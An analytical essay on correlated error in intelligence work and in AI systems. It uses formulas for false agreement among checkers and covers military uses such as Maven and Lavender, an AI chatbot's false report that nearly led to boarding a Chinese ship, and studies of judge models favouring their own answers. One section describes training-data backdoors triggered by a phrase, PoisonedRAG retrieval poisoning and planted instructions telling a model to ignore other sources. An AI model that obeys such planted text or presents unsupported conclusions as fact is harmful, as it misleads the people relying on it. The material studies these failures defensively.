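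Working apart does not prevent such mistakes. In *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, the economist and philosopher Franz Dietrich gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who would have shared theories about the economy and seen the same apparently safe bank balance sheets even if they had never spoken to one another.

### What is a second checker worth?

False agreement occurs when two checkers accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that how often this happens depends only on each checker's error rate and the correlation between their errors.

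Let E₁ equal 1 when the first checker accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and define E₂ in the same way for the second checker. Over many false claims, the averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both checkers accept, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of the two errors is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. Their correlation, ρ, is that covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of each error is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

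FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If an analyst and an assessor each accept 10 percent of false stories about ships, and their errors are independent, they will both accept 1 percent of them. A correlation of 0.4 adds 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6 percentage points, for a total of 4.6 percent. Once the analyst has accepted the dock worker's story, the assessor has a 46 percent chance of accepting it too, compared with 10 percent if their errors were independent.

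A second checker with a different background is often recommended because its errors may correlate less with the first one's, but much of that benefit can be lost if the second checker is less accurate. Suppose two checkers each accept 10 percent of false stories and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, so that both accept 4.6 percent. Replacing the second with one that halves the correlation to 0.2 but accepts 20 percent of false stories lowers this false agreement only to 4.4 percent. A replacement that accepts just 5 percent, with the correlation still at 0.4, lowers it to 3.1 percent. Greater accuracy shrinks both terms of the formula, while lower correlation shrinks only the second. Accuracy also limits false agreement because two checkers cannot both accept more false stories than the better one accepts alone. Diversity is still valuable when accuracy stays the same. Halving the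 correlation while keeping both error rates at 10 percent would lower false agreement to 2.8 percent.

These figures cover only one kind of mistake, accepting a false report. An assessor who rejected every report would never make that mistake, but would also reject every true warning. In 1973, Aman explained away true warnings. The same formula works for that mistake if p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the checkers reject true reports, but a checker can be good at rejecting false reports and bad at accepting true ones, or the reverse.

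### How many votes is a panel worth?

For larger panels, statisticians use a formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys. Suppose n assessors each estimate how likely it is that the ship carries centrifuge parts. Their errors all have the same variance, V, and every pair of assessors has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is then V(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. The average of m fully independent assessors would have a variance of V/m. The two are equal when m, the number of effective votes, is:

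n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, three assessors provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, nine as much as 2.1, and a hundred as much as 2.5. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2.5. The three groups at the start of this section, which are all vulnerable to forged documents, are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for sources whose estimates have normally distributed errors, and found that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies Kish's formula to panels of language models, whose measured correlations are given later.

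The formula assumes that all the pairs are about equally correlated. If eight assessors trained together and the ninth did not, the average correlation hides that the ninth opinion is the most informative. The formula also describes an average over many cases, so it cannot predict whether the panel will be wrong about this ship. And it gives every assessor equal weight, which can be a mistake. If an expert who is right 90 percent of the time sits with two colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 79 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent. The minister would do better to ask the expert alone. This supports the official's complaint that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department on Iraq's nuclear programme.

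### When the assessment directs the search

Assessments also affect what evidence is collected later, because a service uses them to decide where to look next. Researchers have studied this feedback loop closely in predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to select areas for patrols. Police discover crimes where they patrol, so the patrolled area accumulates records, and the software sends more patrols there.

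*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this with an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two neighbourhoods the crime was recorded in. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

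Now replace the neighbourhoods with two ports, East and West, and the police with a service that has one inspection team. The ports are identical, and every inspection turns up one shipment that looks suspicious. The service begins with one genuine record for each port, and then the dock worker's invented story gives East a second. One possible run goes like this:

| Inspection | Port visited | East records | West records | Chance that East is next |
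|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 1 | East | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | East | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | West | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | East | 5 | 2 | 71% |

The service can never learn from these records that the ports are alike. In the long run, East's share of the inspections settles at a random level that depends on the starting records. Averaged over many possible runs, its share stays at 67 percent, compared with 50 percent without the false story. Even without the story, any single run could settle at almost any share, because a few early visits to one port make later visits there more likely.

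The result is worse if the ports differ slightly. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. This can take a very long time. At those rates, if each port started with 100 records, the busier port would not, in the average run, have twice as many records as the other until the quieter one had about 100,000. When the true difference is that small, chance variation in the first few records will usually affect a real service more than the difference does.

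The process speeds up when neighbourhoods differ more and when old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, in which old records gradually disappeared. Of the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 57 percent of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported themselves weakened the loop, since those reports don't depend on where the police are, but the model still settled on the wrong split.

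Ensign and colleagues correct the error by discarding records in proportion to the attention each area receives. If the inspection team spends 90 of its 100 visits at East, it will bring back 90 East records and 10 West records. The service then drops each East record with a probability of 90 percent and each West record with a probability of 10 percent. On average it keeps nine from each port, so the ports correctly appear alike. The service can keep its forecasting software and change only the data it puts in. When Ensign and colleagues did this with PredPol, a widely used policing program, its simulated predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio.

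The correction assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail without this assumption, and it is doubtful in intelligence work. An inspector who has read that East is a smuggling port may find a locked crate suspicious there and ordinary at West. Discarding 90 percent of his reports would correct for how often he looks, but not for his expectations. The model also keeps the true rates fixed, whereas real smugglers may move to West once they notice the inspectors at East. Sending the team to a port chosen at random each day would avoid the loop, but it would require more visits to places where the service expects to find nothing.

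None of this helps if the service asked the wrong question. According to the Senate committee, American collectors working on Iraq were told to find out how much it was producing and where it hid its stocks, not whether it had any. Correcting the records later could not have supplied evidence that the collectors never looked for.

### How doubts disappear

The case officer's first report on the ship reads, "An untested source says the crates may hold centrifuge parts." The analyst shortens this to "A source reports probable centrifuge parts." In the assessors' draft it becomes "The ship is carrying centrifuge parts", and the minister's summary begins with the danger of an enemy bomb. Nobody has lied, and each writer has made the text clearer. But each one started from the previous version, so once the analyst dropped the word "untested", the later writers couldn't see that the source was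 untested.

Doubts also disappear when one conclusion becomes the starting point for another. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the dock worker saw machine parts, an 80 percent chance that such parts would be for centrifuges, and an 80 percent chance that a buyer of centrifuges wants a bomb. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45 percent. An assessor who treats the first two as settled will tell the minister the chance is 80 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports that the Senate committee found this fault in the work on Iraq and called it "layering", because assessments were built on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments".

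Managers did not reliably catch such errors. According to the committee, the manager who approved a finished paper often had not read the raw intelligence behind it. Managers checked new analysts' work more carefully, but often edited a senior analyst's paper without questioning its substance. If no other agency had reviewed such a paper, one person's opinion could reach the president before anyone equally knowledgeable had examined it.

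Even the doubts that stayed in the Iraq estimate were easy to miss. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, conceded in 2004 that the estimate's opening summary lacked sufficient caveats and that apparently not all its readers had looked at the fuller text, according to PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report*. The committee was more critical of the full text than he was, and some of the surviving caveats made matters worse. One was that the agencies were probably seeing only a portion of Iraq's weapons efforts. This admitted a gap in the evidence but suggested that the danger was even greater than the agencies had judged, and it did not mention that the programmes might be dormant.

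Writers have good reasons to cut caveats. A minister with ten minutes cannot weigh every doubt about a dock worker, and American drafting practice aimed for estimates without "unnecessary hedging or ambiguity". But one line is enough to say that the chance is about 45 percent and depends on one man whom nobody has tested. Automated summaries may also drop such caveats. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how certainty changes when language models rewrite text.

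Once that line is gone, the error can spread more easily through the other mechanisms. The finished paper goes back to the analysts, who may count it as a second source when the dock worker sends his next report. It also goes to the people who schedule inspections, and they send the team to East.

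## How do AI systems combine the three roles today?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report falsely claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

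The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command, apparently in its Pacific branch. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the official list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

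According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

### What the chatbot did and who caught the mistake

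The chatbot did only part of the collection. Other people had intercepted the communications, and the analyst chose the ship and the question. The chatbot then drew on the intercepts and the public information, interpreted them together and supplied the conclusion. AI also wrote the paper. The analyst was apparently the only person who could have caught the mistake before the report was finished, and missed it.

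It is unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, the usual name for a fluent statement that a language model produces without evidence. But the chatbot may have misread a real entry, since many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium, have both civilian and nuclear uses. A wrong inference from a real entry is harder to catch than an invented entry, which anyone can spot by opening the manifest. Catching the wrong inference may take someone who knows what a centrifuge needs, as the Energy Department did when it examined Iraq's tubes.

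Schuler notes that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of the Iraq estimate made a similar assumption when they saw the word "credible" beside Curveball's claims. A polished report used to be modest evidence that someone had spent time with the material, because writing one took hours. Software can now produce the same format in seconds, so the format is much weaker evidence of that effort.

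The officials who stopped the operation went back to the underlying intelligence. If they had only reread the report, they would have found a clear document with a plausible conclusion. They were also different people from the analyst, and they had a boarding party's safety to consider. But their check came very late, and CNN's sources do not seem to have explained what prompted it. If a rule required the check, the military has a slow safeguard, but the next false report may get through if someone only happened to be suspicious of this one.

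All of this rests on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of what they said. Two sources described the preparations to board, and one of them and another person said that planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's judgment of how China would have reacted, and China might only have protested.

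CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story appeared in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Outlets in several countries carried the story, but they were repeating CNN's report, not independently confirming it.

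Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, told China's state-run Global Times that intelligence services must keep checking information against multiple sources (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). That is sensible, but multiple sources help only if somebody can see what each one contains. In this case, the chatbot had already used more than one kind of source, and the analyst received them as a single answer.

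CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Schuler reports that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The Pentagon does have general principles that require military AI to be traceable and its users to exercise judgment. A very large number of people now have to apply those principles, since the Pentagon's own platform for AI tools had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Most of them were probably doing office work, and nothing public connects the platform to the ship.

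### Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the US military's best-known AI system for finding targets. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had far more drone video than its staff could watch. The system now puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other reports on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, such as vehicles or launchers. An operator accepts or rejects each one, and the system sends accepted targets on for further checks and a commander's approval.

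In this arrangement, the military decides which sensors feed the system, and the software selects which objects an operator looks at. The software and the operator share the interpretation, and a commander signs off on it. An operator can easily reject a lorry that the software has labelled a tank, but will find it much harder to notice a tank that the software failed to mark, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

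In February 2024, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Newer software is almost certainly better. But a commander could not have learned from an average accuracy rate how unreliable the system was in snow.

Combining the roles is attractive mainly because it saves labour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study by Emelia Probasco for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that about 20 people in the corps could match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the work eliminated was copying information between systems, which is no loss. But some of the 2,000 must also have noticed mistakes while handling the material,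 and a cell of 20 needs deliberate checks to replace those accidental ones.

Maven's role has grown since its operators began using a language model with it. Image recognition can label an object as a launcher, but a language model can also read reports about it and help rank it against other targets, which is closer to assessment. According to The Washington Post, as cited by Military Times, Maven produced coordinates for hundreds of strikes during the Iran war's first day, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but planners had prepared many of the targets earlier, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent checking each one. After the strike on the school in Minab, journalists were still asking whether a human had verified the target.

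### Reports without an analyst

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery, has gone further with some of its products. In June 2025 its then director, Frank Whitworth, said the agency was sending out AI-generated intelligence for which "no human hands" had filled in the template or distributed the result. Software selects what to report from the imagery, interprets it and writes the report. No analyst signs these reports, so the agency is in effect vouching for the software.

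This can be reasonable for narrow questions. If the software counts ships at a pier, the agency can measure how often it is wrong by comparing its counts with those of experienced analysts on thousands of old images. In 2024 the agency began a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for this kind of work. Accreditation resembles source validation, except that it shows how reliable the software has been on past images and cannot show whether today's count is right. Software that explained why the ships were there would be much harder to test, because analysts may never learn the true answer.

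The agency labels these products so that readers know a machine made them. A label on the report about the Chinese ship might have led someone to open the manifest sooner. But if an analyst copies the ship count into a longer paper, the label can get lost, and readers may not know where the number came from, just as the minister in the earlier example never learned that the dock worker was "untested".

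Detections may also determine where a satellite looks next, a practice called tipping and cueing. This saves scarce satellite time, but it can create the same feedback loop as the inspections of the two ports.

### The CIA's plans

The CIA has so far kept an analyst's name on most of what it sends out. According to Fortune (2024), American intelligence agencies used AI to translate foreign languages and alert analysts to developments outside working hours before chatbots became popular. The CIA then developed Osiris, a chatbot that summarises unclassified public and commercial information and answers analysts' follow-up questions. Osiris selects the material and makes a first interpretation, and the analyst is responsible for the rest. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, advised treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have a brilliant idea but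 also makes things up.

Private firms sell similar tools. Fortune describes one from Primer AI, which listed two unnamed intelligence agencies among its customers. The tool searched Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and Discord in 100 languages for early signs of breaking events, and the company advertised targeting as one of its uses. A tool like this selects the few posts, out of millions, that an analyst sees.

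In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency planned to build AI "co-workers" into all its analysts' software within a couple of years. These assistants would help draft and edit judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, while people would still make the important decisions.

Software that compares a draft with the standards could catch some real faults, such as a failure to describe sources or explain uncertainty, but it would not necessarily detect that a well-described source was lying. If the same system also found the reports and drafted the judgment, its approval would add little independent evidence, and the analyst's signature would be only as reliable as the reading the analyst did before signing.

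### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system reportedly went much further in combining the roles and was used to choose people to kill. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war.

According to these officers, Israel had collected surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Lavender gave nearly every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known members. It picked up features they shared, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones, and looked for them in everyone else. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential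 target, and could lower it when they wanted more targets. At one point the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

One officer said that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training examples. Software trained on rescue workers as examples of operatives will give high scores to people who behave like rescue workers. An earlier human judgment about who belonged to Hamas thus shaped everyone else's score, and later officers saw only the score.

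The officers said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system 90 percent accurate. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have had little or no connection to either group. The true number could have been higher, because the staff could check the names only against other Israeli intelligence, which might contain the same mistakes.

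One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the groups had no female fighters. This check would show if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his brother. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 18,500 hours, so examining the targets properly would have removed much of the speed that the army valued in the system.

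The army disputed this account, telling The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack complied with international law and the army's own rules.

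The denial that such systems exist is hard to accept, because in a February 2023 talk the head of AI at Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from the traits of known ones, though he said that people made the decisions. The evidence about the human check is less clear. The figures of 20 seconds and 90 percent come only from Abraham's sources, and no independent investigator has published an audit of the lists. Both sides agree that a person approved the targets, but they disagree about whether that person examined the evidence or mostly accepted the score.

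### Planted and machine-written text

An AI system that collects information from the internet also depends on whoever wrote it. Some of that text now comes from other AI systems, and some from people trying to influence AI systems. False text can reach a model through its training data or through the pages it retrieves to answer a question.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed how few documents might be needed for the first route. They added 250 specially written documents to the training text of models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Every model learned to produce gibberish when given a certain phrase. The larger models trained on far more text, but this did not protect them. The experiment did not test whether a model could be made to state something false about a particular ship,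 which would be much harder to detect than gibberish.

Retrieval is easier to attack than training, because the attacker does not have to wait for a new model to be trained. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted five false texts for each chosen question in a database of millions. One part of each text resembled the question, so that the search software would select the text, and the other part supported the attacker's answer, so that the model would repeat it. The attack worked about 90 percent of the time. A planted page may also contain instructions to the model, such as an order to ignore other sources. Language models receive instructions and documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that this weakness might never be completely fixed.

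Researchers disagree about how much planted text already affects ordinary chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has very few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33 percent of the time. Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), asked four chatbots different questions. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites.

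Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since NewsGuard asked specifically about the network's own claims, sometimes in leading ways. Alyukov and colleagues argued that chatbots mostly cited these sites when there was little reliable material on a subject, known as a data void. This is more worrying for an intelligence analyst than for someone asking about a famous event, because analysts often ask about an obscure company or a single cargo ship, and a handful of planted pages might be all there is on it.

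In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort this can take by publishing a page on his own website that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. Nobody else had written about the subject, so nothing contradicted him.

Machine-written text can mislead readers even when nobody means to deceive. In January 2026 The Guardian found that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the AI company xAI's language model, in answers about the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force and the ownership of an Iranian foundation. An analyst who checked ChatGPT's answer by opening the page it cited would have found another language model's account. This new form of circular reporting is harder to trace because a model that rewrites a claim can remove the matching phrases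 that used to reveal copying.

Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a crew can falsify both. Schuler reports that an Iran-linked group used Anthropic's Claude to help build software that identified and tracked American naval positions from public information. Once a navy knows that its enemy's software uses these broadcasts, it has good reason to broadcast false positions, and its allies' software may read them too.

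### Speed, volume and missed links

Intelligence services use these systems largely because they collect far more than their staff can read. American officials also argue that the US must not fall behind China, which might otherwise keep an advantage in a war. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to a CNN report excerpted on Slashdot. A rule that a second person must read the evidence would count as such a barrier, although some other barriers are surely pointless.

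The September 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, includes arguments for both speed and restraint. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, calls for radical change. He argues that advances in AI are increasing the pressure on intelligence services to meet their customers' demands, and that without new investments and policies the American agencies may become obsolete before they realize it. He has a point, because a minister who can get an instant answer from a commercial chatbot may not wait two days for a better one, and then no intelligence officer would be involved.

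A combined system might also find connections that separate offices miss. In 2009, software that read every report could have compared the father's warning about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab with the intelligence from Yemen, without relying on another office to do it.

But the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of reports. A thousand reports contain about 500,000 pairs. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 looks connected by chance, the system will find five false links, which an analyst can check in an afternoon. A hundred thousand reports contain about five billion pairs, and the same rate produces 50,000 false links. The system therefore has to get much better at rejecting coincidences as it reads more reports. Otherwise the real warning will be lost in noise, as Wohlstetter described at Pearl Harbor.

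Faster drafting also helps less than it seems to if checking takes as long as before. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to compare a report with its sources. In an eight-hour day, they can check at most four reports, even if AI drafts each one in a minute. If a manager sees how quickly the drafts appear and asks for 20 that day, at least 16 won't be properly checked. According to Geo News, CNN's sources warned that pressure for speed could lead analysts to accept AI-generated conclusions without enough verification.

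In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward speed and legibility, so analysts who work this way for years gradually find it harder to sustain deep understanding or hold back from a conclusion. Nobody intends this, and it rarely causes an immediate error. He wants analysts to choose their approach to a problem explicitly instead of letting the software determine it by default.

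If intelligence is delegation, as Martin describes it, an analyst who gives the question to a chatbot is delegating it again. That can work well when the analyst knows enough to recognise a bad answer. The commanders who received the report about the Chinese ship did not know that the analyst had used a chatbot, so they had no reason to ask whether the analyst could judge its answer.

Edmondson's point about delayed errors also limits how much anyone can learn from the ship's case. Officials examined the report about the ship because they were about to board a foreign vessel based on it. Most intelligence reports don't lead to an operation like that. A false one may just go into a file on a company or a country, where the next analyst or AI system will find it and treat it as evidence.

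## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A second AI model might catch a false report like the one about the Chinese ship. A service could buy its models from two companies, much as a government keeps competing analysts in different agencies. The benefit would depend on how accurate the second model is and how often both models are wrong about the same reports. Researchers have measured both, but mostly on exam questions and other short tasks with known answers.

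### Wrong answers in common

Two accurate AI models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so their overall agreement doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. A more informative measure is how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for more than 350 language models. On a public leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

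Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. The differences between pairs of models are more useful to a buyer. On the Stanford leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the match rate by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more there, and Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match about 74 percent of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy added only about five points, slightly less than sharing a developer did.

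A few pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. When a Google model and one sold by the company Writer both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although neither company had publicly said the models were related. A service that bought both would have received nearly the same judgments from each.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are, allowing for their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results will match on 82 percent. If two real models match on 91 percent, they score 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. A score of 0 means that they are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy. The full measure also counts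 two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

The researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this similarity, and an unusual model design did not seem enough to prevent it.

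Some of the similarity could come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. If a key contains 30 mistakes, two models that know every correct answer will lose marks on the same 30 questions and appear to share misconceptions. But Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between models' errors even on a set of simple, carefully checked statements, so bad answer keys can't be the whole explanation.

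Newer models can also become more similar in their mistakes and still fail together less often. In the earlier example, two checkers with error rates of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.4 let 4.6 percent of false reports past both of them. Now suppose that better models each accept only 2 percent, but the correlation rises to 0.6. By the same formula, about 1.2 percent get past both. But once the first model has accepted a false report, the second now has a 61 percent chance of accepting it too, up from 46 percent. The second model therefore catches a smaller share of the first one's errors as the models improve, and by then people may have stopped looking for errors themselves.

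### Nine judges

A judge model is a language model that checks or grades text, often the output of another model. Kohli tested a panel of nine from seven families (developers' lines of related models), including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the main task, the judges classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct.

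The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The results were similar on three other tasks:

| Task (1,000 items each) | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Expected accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
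| Comparing two sentences, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation of an event | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four tasks, the best judge alone would have done better than the panel, though nobody could have identified it without an answer key. On the main task, all nine judges were wrong about the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong about fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, so an intelligence service that treated unanimity as near-proof would be making a serious mistake.

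Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes. The best reliable result closed only 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had with independent errors.

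The answer key for the sentence tasks may make the panel look worse than it was. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a judge that differs from a narrow human majority may have a defensible reading. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes.

### Testing two models with contradictory claims

Gorbett and colleagues studied how two models judge the same claim. They used 15 open models from five families, which anyone can download and examine internally. For each model, they looked at its written answer and at a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity.

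With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of the false claims. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Two of the five families had only one model each. Both models were relatively inaccurate and appeared only in the mixed pairs, which made those pairs look worse. Without those two families, the second type of probe gave 8.4 percent for both kinds of pair. Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, so lowering it modestly could not reduce false agreement much.

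Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5 to 29 percent. Buyers would therefore learn more by testing a particular pair on material like their own than by checking that the two models came from different companies.

Such a test normally requires someone to know which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without that knowledge. They gave each model two opposite claims separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one must be true, so if two models both accept both claims, anyone can tell that they share an error without doing the arithmetic.

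For the ship, the two claims might be "The crates hold centrifuge parts" and "The crates hold no centrifuge parts". Two models that accept both are unreliable. But if the crates really hold milking machines and both models accept the dock worker's account, they will accept the first claim and reject the second. Their answers are consistent, so the test doesn't detect the error. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip and prove that no analysis of the answers alone can reveal how many there are, because the answers would look the same if the other claim in each pair were true.

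How much the test catches depends on the models and the material. Many models are biased toward answering yes, which makes contradictions common. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the test caught between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the set of claims. It works least well on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones an intelligence service would most want to use. It would also have missed the intelligence failures described earlier, because Aman's view of Egypt in 1973 and the CIA's view of Iraq were both consistent.

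People can still look for shared flips by checking some of the claims on which the models agree, starting with those where the probes were least certain. In the experiments, about 23 percent of the claims in the least certain tenth were shared errors, compared with 10 percent of claims picked at random. This is a reasonable use of a few hours of an analyst's time, but it requires access to the models' internal activity, which companies seldom give customers.

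### Models that favour their own answers

A judge model may also favour text it wrote, a tendency called self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists it alongside other known biases, such as a preference for longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Self-preference matters most when a service uses one model both to draft a report and to approve it.

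*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, which makes bias hard to measure. Goel and colleagues addressed this by using questions with known answers. Nine judges, who did not see the answer key, graded 39 models' written answers to thousands of difficult questions. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Meta model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Meta model 51 percent.

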